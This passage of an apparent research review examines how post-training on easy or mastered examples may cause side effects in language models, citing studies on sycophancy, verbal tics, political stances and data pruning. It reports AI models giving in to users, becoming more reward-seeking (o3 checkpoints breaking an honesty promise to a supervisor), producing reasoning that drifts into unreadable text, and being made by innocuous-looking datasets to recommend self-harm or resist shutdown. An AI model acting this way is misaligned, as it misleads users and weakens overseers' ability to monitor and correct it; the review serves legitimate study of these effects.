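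The two studies also agree that Tülu 3 became less likely to give in after DPO on all three tests. Its preference data came from a broad pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 teachers and ran DPO again, the rate at which the model gave in without a named answer rose to 27.0 percent. So preference training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the responses.

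On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 scored 84.8 percent after SFT and 92.0 percent after DPO, so the SFT score was 92 percent of the DPO score. This ratio somewhat overstates the importance of the early stages, because a model that ignored the user's views would still match them about half the time. Measured from 50 percent, SFT accounts for 83 percent of the later score. SFT still clearly contributes a lot. On ELEPHANT's advice questions, Olmo 3 offered emotional validation in 47 percent of its coherent responses before SFT and 84 percent afterwards, compared with 19 percent for people.

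Yang, Zehr and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a direction inside the model associated with sycophancy. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three model families, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The highest-scoring SFT data tended to be subjective and full of words such as "glad" and "pleased". This fits the idea that SFT teaches a manner along with the content, but SFT would do that whether or not the model already knew the content.

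Counting examples this way may understate the effect of DPO, which learns from the difference between two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that even small differences can have a large effect when almost every pair shares them.

The largest increase on the opinion benchmark after SFT was 11.7 points, during Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage, which followed preference training. The researchers could not score the data for that stage because Olmo 3's developers had released the prompts but no responses, so it is unclear what caused the increase or whether the model had already mastered many of the problems.

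### More pairs and more steps

If training past mastery made models sycophantic, the effect should keep growing after the model has learned what the data can teach it. Blank and colleagues trained separate models on random samples of the Qwen3 pairs, with a single pass through each:

| Pairs in training | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
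| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Sycophancy rose with the amount of data, but the increase slowed. Each extra 1,000 pairs added about 0.3 percentage points between 20,000 and 50,000 pairs, but less than 0.1 between 75,000 and 100,000. The model's accuracy in ranking pairs followed a similar curve. This suggests that the model becomes sycophantic mainly while learning to tell the two teachers apart, rather than afterward. But each model saw every pair only once, so the experiment does not show what repeated training on mastered pairs would do.

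Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked sycophancy during a longer run of reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on about 31,000 prompts, with a language model grading the answers. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one copy of the model with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that suppressed it. The instructions for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

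After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test conversations, compared with 36.9 percent for the copies trained to suppress it and 37.9 percent for a neutral baseline. The difference was in the same direction in all 20 comparisons. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, they found differences in both directions.

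The gap between the two groups grew fairly steadily throughout training, by between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points per 100 steps. It was 0.3 points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. This shows that a consistent preference for agreement can keep changing a model for as long as training rewards it. If easy prompts had a particularly strong effect, the gap might have grown faster as more prompts became easy, but it did not. The test is weak, because nobody measured how many prompts the model had mastered at each point, and a rubric's scores can keep rising after an answer is good enough.

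## Do trained habits spread into the values a model expresses elsewhere?

A habit that training rewards on some prompts can also appear on prompts where it was never rewarded. The best-documented cases involve words and tone. The evidence that a model's stances and aims shift similarly is more mixed. Most of the studies did not record how well the model already handled its training examples. One experiment compared a model that could already do most of its task with two that could not, and its result is evidence against the worry about easy examples.

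### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit largely to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions.

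The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

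Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 per hundred responses with the instructions and from 3 to 9 per ten thousand without them, most users would never notice the second increase.

The habit could also spread through later training data, because developers often reuse a model's rollouts as SFT examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and on further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

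A model's own rollouts are usually easy SFT examples for that model or a close successor, because their loss is low. Training on a random sample of them should leave a habit about as common as before, since SFT moves a habit toward its frequency in the data. But if the developer filters the rollouts in a way that favors the habit, it becomes more common. Suppose 10 percent of rollouts mention a goblin, and the filter is twice as likely to keep those as the others. They then make up 18 percent of the SFT data. If each new model matches its data and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 31 percent and then 47 percent.

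OpenAI does not report how well the models already performed on the prompts where they learned to mention goblins. Mentioning a goblin rarely makes an answer more correct, so the reward may have mattered most when the answers were otherwise equally good. The reward could also have favoured goblins on prompts that were hard for the model.

### Traits that come along with success

A trait can spread even if no reward favours it, as long as it tends to appear in responses that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a trait visible in the text, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability.

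For example, suppose half of the answers to the rice question open with a greeting. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the share with a greeting rises from 50 to 55 percent. The increase is the same whether the greeting itself was rewarded or just accompanied better arithmetic.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, most of which came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Five of the nine models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint on a separate test. Wrong hints had almost no influence by the end of training on models whose training hints were right 25 percent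 of the time or less, or on models trained without hints.

The models probably learned to follow hints because they had not yet mastered the arithmetic. A model that can already do the sums gets the reward without the hint, and would lose it by following a wrong hint. The models trained without hints learned the task, reaching 99 percent accuracy within 100 updates. So in this experiment, mastering the questions early would probably have kept a model from learning the bad habit.

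When every rollout on a prompt gets the same reward, a trait can change on that prompt only through what the model learns from other prompts or through other terms in the loss.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during 20 steps of GRPO on grade-school problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers became weaker. These changes levelled off after about three to five steps, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The Price equation matched the changes closely in both experiments, but it only accounts for a change between two existing checkpoints and can't forecast which traits will spread later in a run.

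### Small preferences for particular words

The best-known verbal habit of language models is overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for the cause in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious explanation such as a new disease. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts and kept the 21 of those words that it also used significantly more often than human authors did.

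These words were not unusually common in Wikipedia, news text or older scientific abstracts, so ordinary training text did not seem to explain them. Juzek and Ward also measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about each word of an abstract. The base version's uncertainty was nearly the same for human abstracts (1.62) and ChatGPT's (1.63). The chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, was less uncertain about ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than human ones (1.05). This fits the idea that fine-tuning or RLHF is responsible, but the difference could come from features of ChatGPT's writing other than the 21 words. An experiment on human preferences was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

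A follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave clearer results. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base version, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

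They then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from African countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of about the same length, written from the same summary, and picked the one with many more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

This preference is statistically significant but tiny, even though Juzek and Ward had picked the pairs with the largest differences in vocabulary. They also discarded almost half of the possible ratings, mainly because many participants failed attention checks. But RLHF can amplify a tiny preference, even if the model doesn't keep training on examples it has already mastered. This preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the preferred version by about seven.

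It is still unclear how much of the overuse comes from preference learning. The tuned Llama model had also gone through instruction tuning, which Juzek and Ward consider an unlikely cause. The mentions of creatures in GPT-5.5's SFT data are a reason for caution about dismissing instruction tuning, because a model can pick up a verbal tic from examples as well as from rewards.

### Stances on contested topics

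Choosing "nuanced" over "complex" doesn't change a model's position on anything. To see when a model acquires its positions, Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion. They first trained the models with SFT on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers.

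The models' stances soon came to resemble those in the data. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca ones supported the position in question. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach opinions on immigration, but training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral responses on that topic by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share.

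Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models for three epochs on common preference data. They conclude that this stage changed stances little. The changes in the share of neutral responses after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points, were:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

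These changes are smaller than the largest effect of SFT, but a 24-point drop seems too large to call "little". Neutral responses also became less common in all nine cases. The model's responses mostly became more supportive with PPO and SimPO, but more opposed on immigration and climate change with DPO.

The timing of these stance shifts is more relevant to easy examples. Almost all of them were close to their peak by 42 percent of the way through training, early in the second of three epochs. The model had seen every pair once by then, and a further pass and a half added little. This counts against the stronger worry that training on mastered pairs keeps reshaping a model's values. The test is imprecise, because a stance counted as close to its peak once it was within the margin of error, and nobody measured how many pairs had become easy.

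Bhatia and colleagues think the preference data had little effect on the model's values because the two responses in a pair usually took similar stances. Most pairs differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. The same data could therefore change a model's style a lot while leaving its opinions mostly unchanged.

To test this explanation, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the supportive responses were labeled as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

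DPO had a larger effect when the labels agreed with the model's existing leaning. This doesn't show that easy pairs matter most, because the model was far from having mastered this preference: support rose by 53 points, so it can't have started above 47 percent. The squeezing effect could explain part of the asymmetry, because it shifts probability toward responses the model already tends to give.

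The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can matter more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model's behaviour after SFT helps predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but how often it shows a given behaviour can change dramatically. The developers' predictions improved when they also considered how much the reward favoured each behaviour.

In their formula for GRPO, the push toward a behaviour in each batch is proportional to the share of rollouts that show it multiplied by their average advantage. With the same average advantage, a behaviour in 20 percent of rollouts gets ten times the push of one in 2 percent. SFT therefore affects later reinforcement learning by making some behaviours common enough for it to amplify.

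The formula also suggests how easy prompts could affect values. GRPO magnifies small reward differences between otherwise equal answers, so if a reward model scores one stance slightly higher, that difference would count for more on an easy prompt than on a hard one. It would take an experiment to show that this changes a model's stances in practice.

### Side effects of harmless-looking data

Training data that expresses no values can also change a model's values. In earlier studies, models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, and models trained on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) also cites a dataset for teaching business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

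Ye and colleagues tried to produce such datasets automatically. They chose eight target behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. For each, they searched for sets of about 150 examples that looked like ordinary training data but made a small model show the behaviour more often. One method repeatedly revised descriptions of datasets and kept the ones that worked best. Another trained a model to rewrite answers from real training data, rewarding each rewritten answer according to how much a training step on it would encourage the target behaviour.

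The search produced 6,575 datasets, many of which also affected larger models and models from other families. Machine learning researchers predicted a dataset's side effect correctly 63 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same test. People who review training data for problems could therefore miss many of these effects.

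The number of datasets is weak evidence of how common such effects are in ordinary training, because Ye and colleagues searched for them deliberately. Some of the effects may also be small, because a dataset could qualify if the behaviour rose above the margin of error for the untrained model and appeared in at least three test responses. The researchers did not select examples by how well the model already handled them, so the results don't show whether easy examples cause more side effects than hard ones.

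Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to predict such shifts before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers measure how much further a training dataset's responses lie along that direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. A large difference suggests that training on the dataset will strengthen the trait.

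By this measure, an SFT example should have little effect if the model would have answered in almost the same words, because the two responses would lie at nearly the same point. An example with easy content but an unfamiliar manner could still have a large effect. For instance, if the model would have written "450 grams" and the target response adds effusive praise for the user's question, the two differ mostly in manner.

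Predictions of this kind can fail when the cause is spread across a whole dataset. In Blank and colleagues' study of how sycophancy transfers from teacher models, removing the pairs that best matched the change inside the model did not make it less sycophantic.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

If RLVR rewards only the final answer, it puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. The paper proves that drift has no upper limit under such a reward, because the reasoning can become arbitrarily strange while the answers stay correct. SFT does limit drift, because it trains the model to match a fixed set of examples.

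They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that always answers correctly has drifted from people who sometimes make mistakes, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to give up readable reasoning to get more answers right.

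Their experiment bears more directly on easy examples. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using either RLVR or SFT. To measure readability, they gave other language models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer it led to. A negative score in the last column means that reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning from SFT:

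| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often kept writing new ones after giving its answer. Because the checker graded only the last answer, much of what Qwen had to learn was when to stop. Its reasoning stayed about as readable as it did under SFT. The other two models had to learn more of the task itself, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Checkpoints with similar accuracy showed much the same pattern.

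Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving a problem, which is almost the opposite of the worry about easy examples. The drift also differed from run to run. Llama models trained with different random seeds were less able to follow one another's reasoning after RLVR than after SFT, and the same was true among the Gemma models.

However, the experiment compared only three models, all from different families, so something other than prior ability may explain the difference. It also did not test what happens long after a model masters the task, since even Qwen failed about a fifth of the problems. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' much longer run on a single problem, the model's reasoning about that problem turned into unintelligible multilingual text well after the model had learned the answer. New tasks and extreme repetition may both cause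 drift, in different ways.

### Learning to pursue the reward

Training may also change what a model is trying to achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used synthetic documents to give copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader, and these experiments show how large the shift can be.

In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training:

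| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise, if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training continued. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document they were trained on.

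The study compared earlier and later checkpoints, not easy and hard problems. By the later checkpoints, the model had presumably mastered more of its training problems, but it had also had more practice at everything else. The effect also may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, compared Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect.

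Reward-seeking may grow because it works on many different tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this toy model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

If a training run makes 1,000 updates in a single environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

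How varied a set of problems is does not determine how hard it is, though. If correctness is the only reward and every rollout solves a problem, reward-seeking rollouts score no higher than the others, so GRPO does not favour them. Any growth in reward-seeking would then have to come from problems where it still improves the score, or from rewards that also distinguish between correct answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers tell these sources apart.

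## Does removing or down-weighting easy examples help?

If easy examples cause side effects, developers could remove them or give them less weight. Many studies have tried something similar, but usually to save computing time or raise benchmark scores, so they provide mostly indirect evidence about length, variety and sycophancy. Their benchmark results also conflict, partly because almost every study defines "easy" differently.

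### Pruning SFT data by loss

A common way to prune a dataset is to rank its examples by a model's average loss or perplexity on each one, then keep only part of the ranking. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked a sample of web pretraining text by perplexity and trained small models from scratch on the low, middle or high part. The easiest, low-perplexity text never gave the best result. Keeping only the middle half lowered perplexity on new text by 0.97 percent compared with using everything.

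The best ranking came from a model with 52 billion parameters. Text that is predictable to that model is not yet easy for an untrained model with 124 million parameters, so this experiment did not test the effect of continuing to train a model on examples it has already mastered.

In SFT, which examples are best to remove depends on the size of the training set. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its worked solution, since a strong model failed more often on problems with longer solutions. The researchers removed the 10 percent of examples with either the shortest or the longest solutions from mathematics training sets of different sizes. Removing the shortest had little effect on accuracy with small sets but raised it with large ones. Removing the longest raised accuracy with small sets and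 lowered it with large ones.

They explain this with two gaps. The first is that a model trained on a few very hard problems doesn't learn to reliably solve even similar ones. The second is that a model trained on easy problems learns to solve those, but the skill doesn't extend to harder ones. More data narrows the first gap, so hard examples become more useful as the dataset grows.

To test the explanation, they fine-tuned a model on synthetic arithmetic problems whose difficulty they controlled by the number of operations. Training on relatively easy problems improved the model's results on easy test problems but made it worse at harder ones than before. This is a harmful side effect of easy data, but it affects ability rather than style.

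Dataset size does not settle the matter alone. When the researchers split three datasets into thirds by solution length and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third, the easy third won in the two larger datasets:

| Dataset | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

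The thirds are relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may be as hard as the middle third of another. A rule such as "drop the easiest 10 percent" may therefore help with one dataset and hurt with another.

These comparisons measured accuracy, but removing the shortest solutions should also affect the length of the model's answers. It raises the average length of the remaining solutions, and SFT moves the model toward the lengths in its training data. Pruning easy examples could therefore make the model more long-winded. The same may happen in RLVR, where training on easy problems tends to shorten answers.

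### Pruning examples and tokens together

Loss alone does not show whether a model is sure of itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the Pruning Gamble*, combine perplexity with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Their method, Q-Tuning, sorts the examples in each batch into four groups:

| | Model is certain | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | Mastered: drop the example | Right but unsure: keep all of it |
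| High perplexity | Confidently wrong: keep it, but remove some tokens | Probably noise: drop the example |

Because Q-Tuning repeats the sorting throughout training, it can start dropping an example once the model has learned it. Llama 3 8B scored 48.1 percent on GSM8K after training this way on 35 percent of the data, 6.0 points more than after training on all of it. With the best competing pruning method, the model scored 3.9 points less than with all the data, so pruning is risky when the selection rule is poor.

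Q-Tuning discards noise and mastered examples together, so this gain does not show that the mastered examples were harmful. The main benchmarks tested knowledge, reading and arithmetic, so the scores don't show whether the model's style changed.

In a long, predictable answer, a mannerism such as "Great question!" barely raises the average perplexity, so Q-Tuning would probably drop the whole example as mastered. Like any filter based on average loss, it could keep a short answer with the same phrase, because the phrase raises that answer's average more. If Q-Tuning then classifies the example as confidently wrong, it removes tokens from the stretches with the highest perplexity, which might include the phrase.

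### Three rules for preference pairs

Three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about which pairs are most useful in DPO. Qi and colleagues kept the hardest 10 percent, which were the pairs with the lowest margins as measured by a Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO. Pairs that this model ranks wrongly have negative margins, so the method selects them first. If they make up more than a tenth of the dataset, it selects only misranked pairs.

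Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, kept the easiest half of a dataset of preference pairs. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in two at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged each pair's losses. A pair with a low average loss counts as easy because a model can learn to rank it correctly by training on other pairs.

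Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, kept every preference pair but multiplied each pair's DPO loss by p^0.05, where p = σ(margin) is the probability the model assigns to the chosen response being better. They wanted training to concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly, because earlier work had found that DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs.

All three rules raised at least one score on AlpacaEval 2. The training setups and judges differed, so the results are comparable only within a row:

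| Study, model and data | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Same, with the new rule | Raw win rate, DPO | Same, with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Tülu 3 8B, Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Qi, Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| Gao, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Gao, Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
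| Liu, Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 22.5% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| Liu, Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own responses | 48.2% | 54.7% | 47.5% | 49.8% |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because FocalPO hardly changes the training on mastered pairs. The weight of a pair under its loss is (1 − p) × p^0.05 × (1 + 0.05 × log p), compared with 1 − p under DPO. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also tried a variant that multiplies the loss by 1 − p, which emphasizes misranked pairs:

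| Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Variant for misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

FocalPO mainly reduces the influence of pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, and easy pairs gain influence only as a result. FocalPO and the method of Gao and colleagues therefore both support limiting the hardest pairs, but neither shows that a model benefits from more training on pairs it has mastered.

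The variant is a more direct test of down-weighting easy pairs. It cuts the weight of a pair at margin 4 to about a thirtieth of its weight in DPO, and Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse than DPO. This suggests that easy pairs still help. However, the variant also gives misranked pairs more weight, which may be why it performed worse.

On Skywork, some of the improvement that Qi and colleagues found came from using less data. Training on a random 10 percent of the pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.6 percent, about 60 percent of the way from the full dataset's result to the hardest tenth's. On their other three datasets, training on a random tenth gave a slightly lower win rate than training on the full set.

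Qi and colleagues also tested the method of Gao and colleagues, keeping only the easiest 10 percent of pairs. On UltraFeedback it reached 16.7 percent, below the 17.5 percent for a random 10 percent. But Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few of the easiest pairs gives poor results, and they recommended keeping half for this dataset. Removing the hardest pairs can therefore help even if training on only the easiest ones does not.

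### What the choice of pairs changed besides the score

When the raw win rate rises more than the length-controlled one, the model has probably started writing longer answers. This happened with both of Gao and colleagues' models in the table. With Mistral 7B, the raw rate rose by 16.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 12.0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses and suspect a bias in the data.

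This is some of the best evidence that easy preference pairs can make a model long-winded, since the method removes the hard ones. It fits the idea that the better response in an obvious pair is often the longer and more complete one. But in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback also raised the raw win rate by 2.7 points while the length-controlled rate stayed the same, so hard pairs in that dataset may favour longer answers too. With FocalPO, Llama 3's length-controlled rate rose more than its raw rate, which suggests shorter answers.

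Training on easy examples may also make a model's answers less varied. After training on the easy half, the models of Gao and colleagues gave higher probabilities to the responses they generated for test prompts. The researchers count this confidence as an improvement, but they did not test in their main comparison whether the answers were less varied.

Removing easy pairs can also make a reward model less accurate. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the same selections and tested how often each preferred the better of two responses. On reasoning questions, the model trained on the hardest tenth of the RLHFlow dataset was right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for a random tenth and 77.2 percent for the full set. The random tenth was just as small, so most of this loss came from the choice of pairs rather than the smaller amount of data.

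On Skywork, training on only the hardest tenth of pairs lowered reasoning accuracy from 83.5 to 61.4 percent. A random tenth lowered it almost as much, to 63.4 percent, so the main problem there was the small size of the dataset. The hardest tenth did raise accuracy on difficult chat questions, from 68.9 to 77.9 percent. Easy pairs may therefore teach a reward model broad skills that it does not learn from close comparisons.

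Compared with DPO, FocalPO lowered Llama 3's score on grade-school mathematics from 75.4 to 72.6 percent and raised its score on a test of truthfulness from 56.3 to 59.7 percent. The truthfulness test covers common misconceptions, not whether the model gives in to a user, and the chat benchmarks in these studies don't measure sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues tried and failed to filter sycophancy out of preference data, though they did not select examples by difficulty.

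### Label noise or limited capacity?

Gao and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main reason hard pairs hurt performance. They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40 percent of a small dataset, and performance still declined when training reached those pairs.

The test rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, swapping every label would make 70 percent wrong, so we wouldn't expect performance to improve. A second test swapped only the pairs that an outside reward model ranked the other way. It raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 15.4 percent, far less than removing the hard half did. But this test misses any wrong labels that the reward model also gets wrong. Hard pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on a smaller,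 cleaner dataset.

Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the cleaner dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. They estimate that performance peaked with the easiest 64 percent of pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. This supports their explanation, though a larger model may also be less affected by a few wrong labels.

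If capacity is the cause, removing hard pairs should help less as models improve, and a filtering rule tuned on an old model could leave a new one with little to learn. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from a ranking made with a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own. The choice of ranking model mattered less in Qi and colleagues' experiments, where rankings from Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 led to similar reward-model scores.

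### Learning from responses the model could beat

One might also call a pair easy if the model can already write something better than the chosen response. Removing such pairs would be a mistake, according to Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO to prefer the responses of one small Qwen 2.5 model to those of an even smaller one. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

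| Preferred teacher (own score) | Rejected teacher (own score) | Tülu 3 8B before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | | 57.2 | 63.0 |

Responses from the first pair of teachers worked as well as the original data, which came from much stronger models, with GPT-4o choosing the better responses. Even the second pair helped, although its better teacher scored 11.4 points below the model being trained. When Geng and colleagues used SFT to imitate weak responses, models got worse. DPO can succeed because it learns from the difference between two responses, and that difference may improve the model even when both responses are poor.

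Across 21 pairs of Qwen teachers, Tülu's results improved as the quality gap between the teachers' responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. A larger gap should make a pair easier to rank, so easier pairs helped up to a point. Pairing the largest teacher (72 billion parameters) with one of 32 or 14 billion left Tülu worse than before DPO. The narrow gap may be one reason. Another, which Geng and colleagues suggest, is that both responses were much better than Tülu's own and both became less likely during training.

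The same mechanism can greatly exaggerate a stylistic habit. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses that differed in their number of bold section headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
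| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

None of the responses in the third DPO comparison taught the model anything about headings, and its habit barely changed. But when the chosen response always had one heading more, the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. It had never seen a training response with more than three. (The overshoot after SFT on nine headings is harder to explain. Perhaps the model tends to continue a pattern of headings once it has started one.)

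This is the kind of runaway habit we would expect if the worry about easy examples is right. The model could probably tell three headings from two early in training, and DPO would have kept training it to prefer the extra heading after that. However, Geng and colleagues did not report how the number of headings grew as the pairs became easy. Matching the number of headings in each pair removes the cause, but dropping the easy pairs would not, because the chosen response also has the extra heading in the remaining pairs.

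Training on the weak pairs, which used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, also made Tülu more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its average score for resisting them fell from 90.1 to 74.7 percent, compared with 79.1 percent after training on the original preference data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the weak pairs taught Tülu to resist jailbreaks less because the larger Qwen teacher was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one.

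### Prompts with suspiciously high rewards

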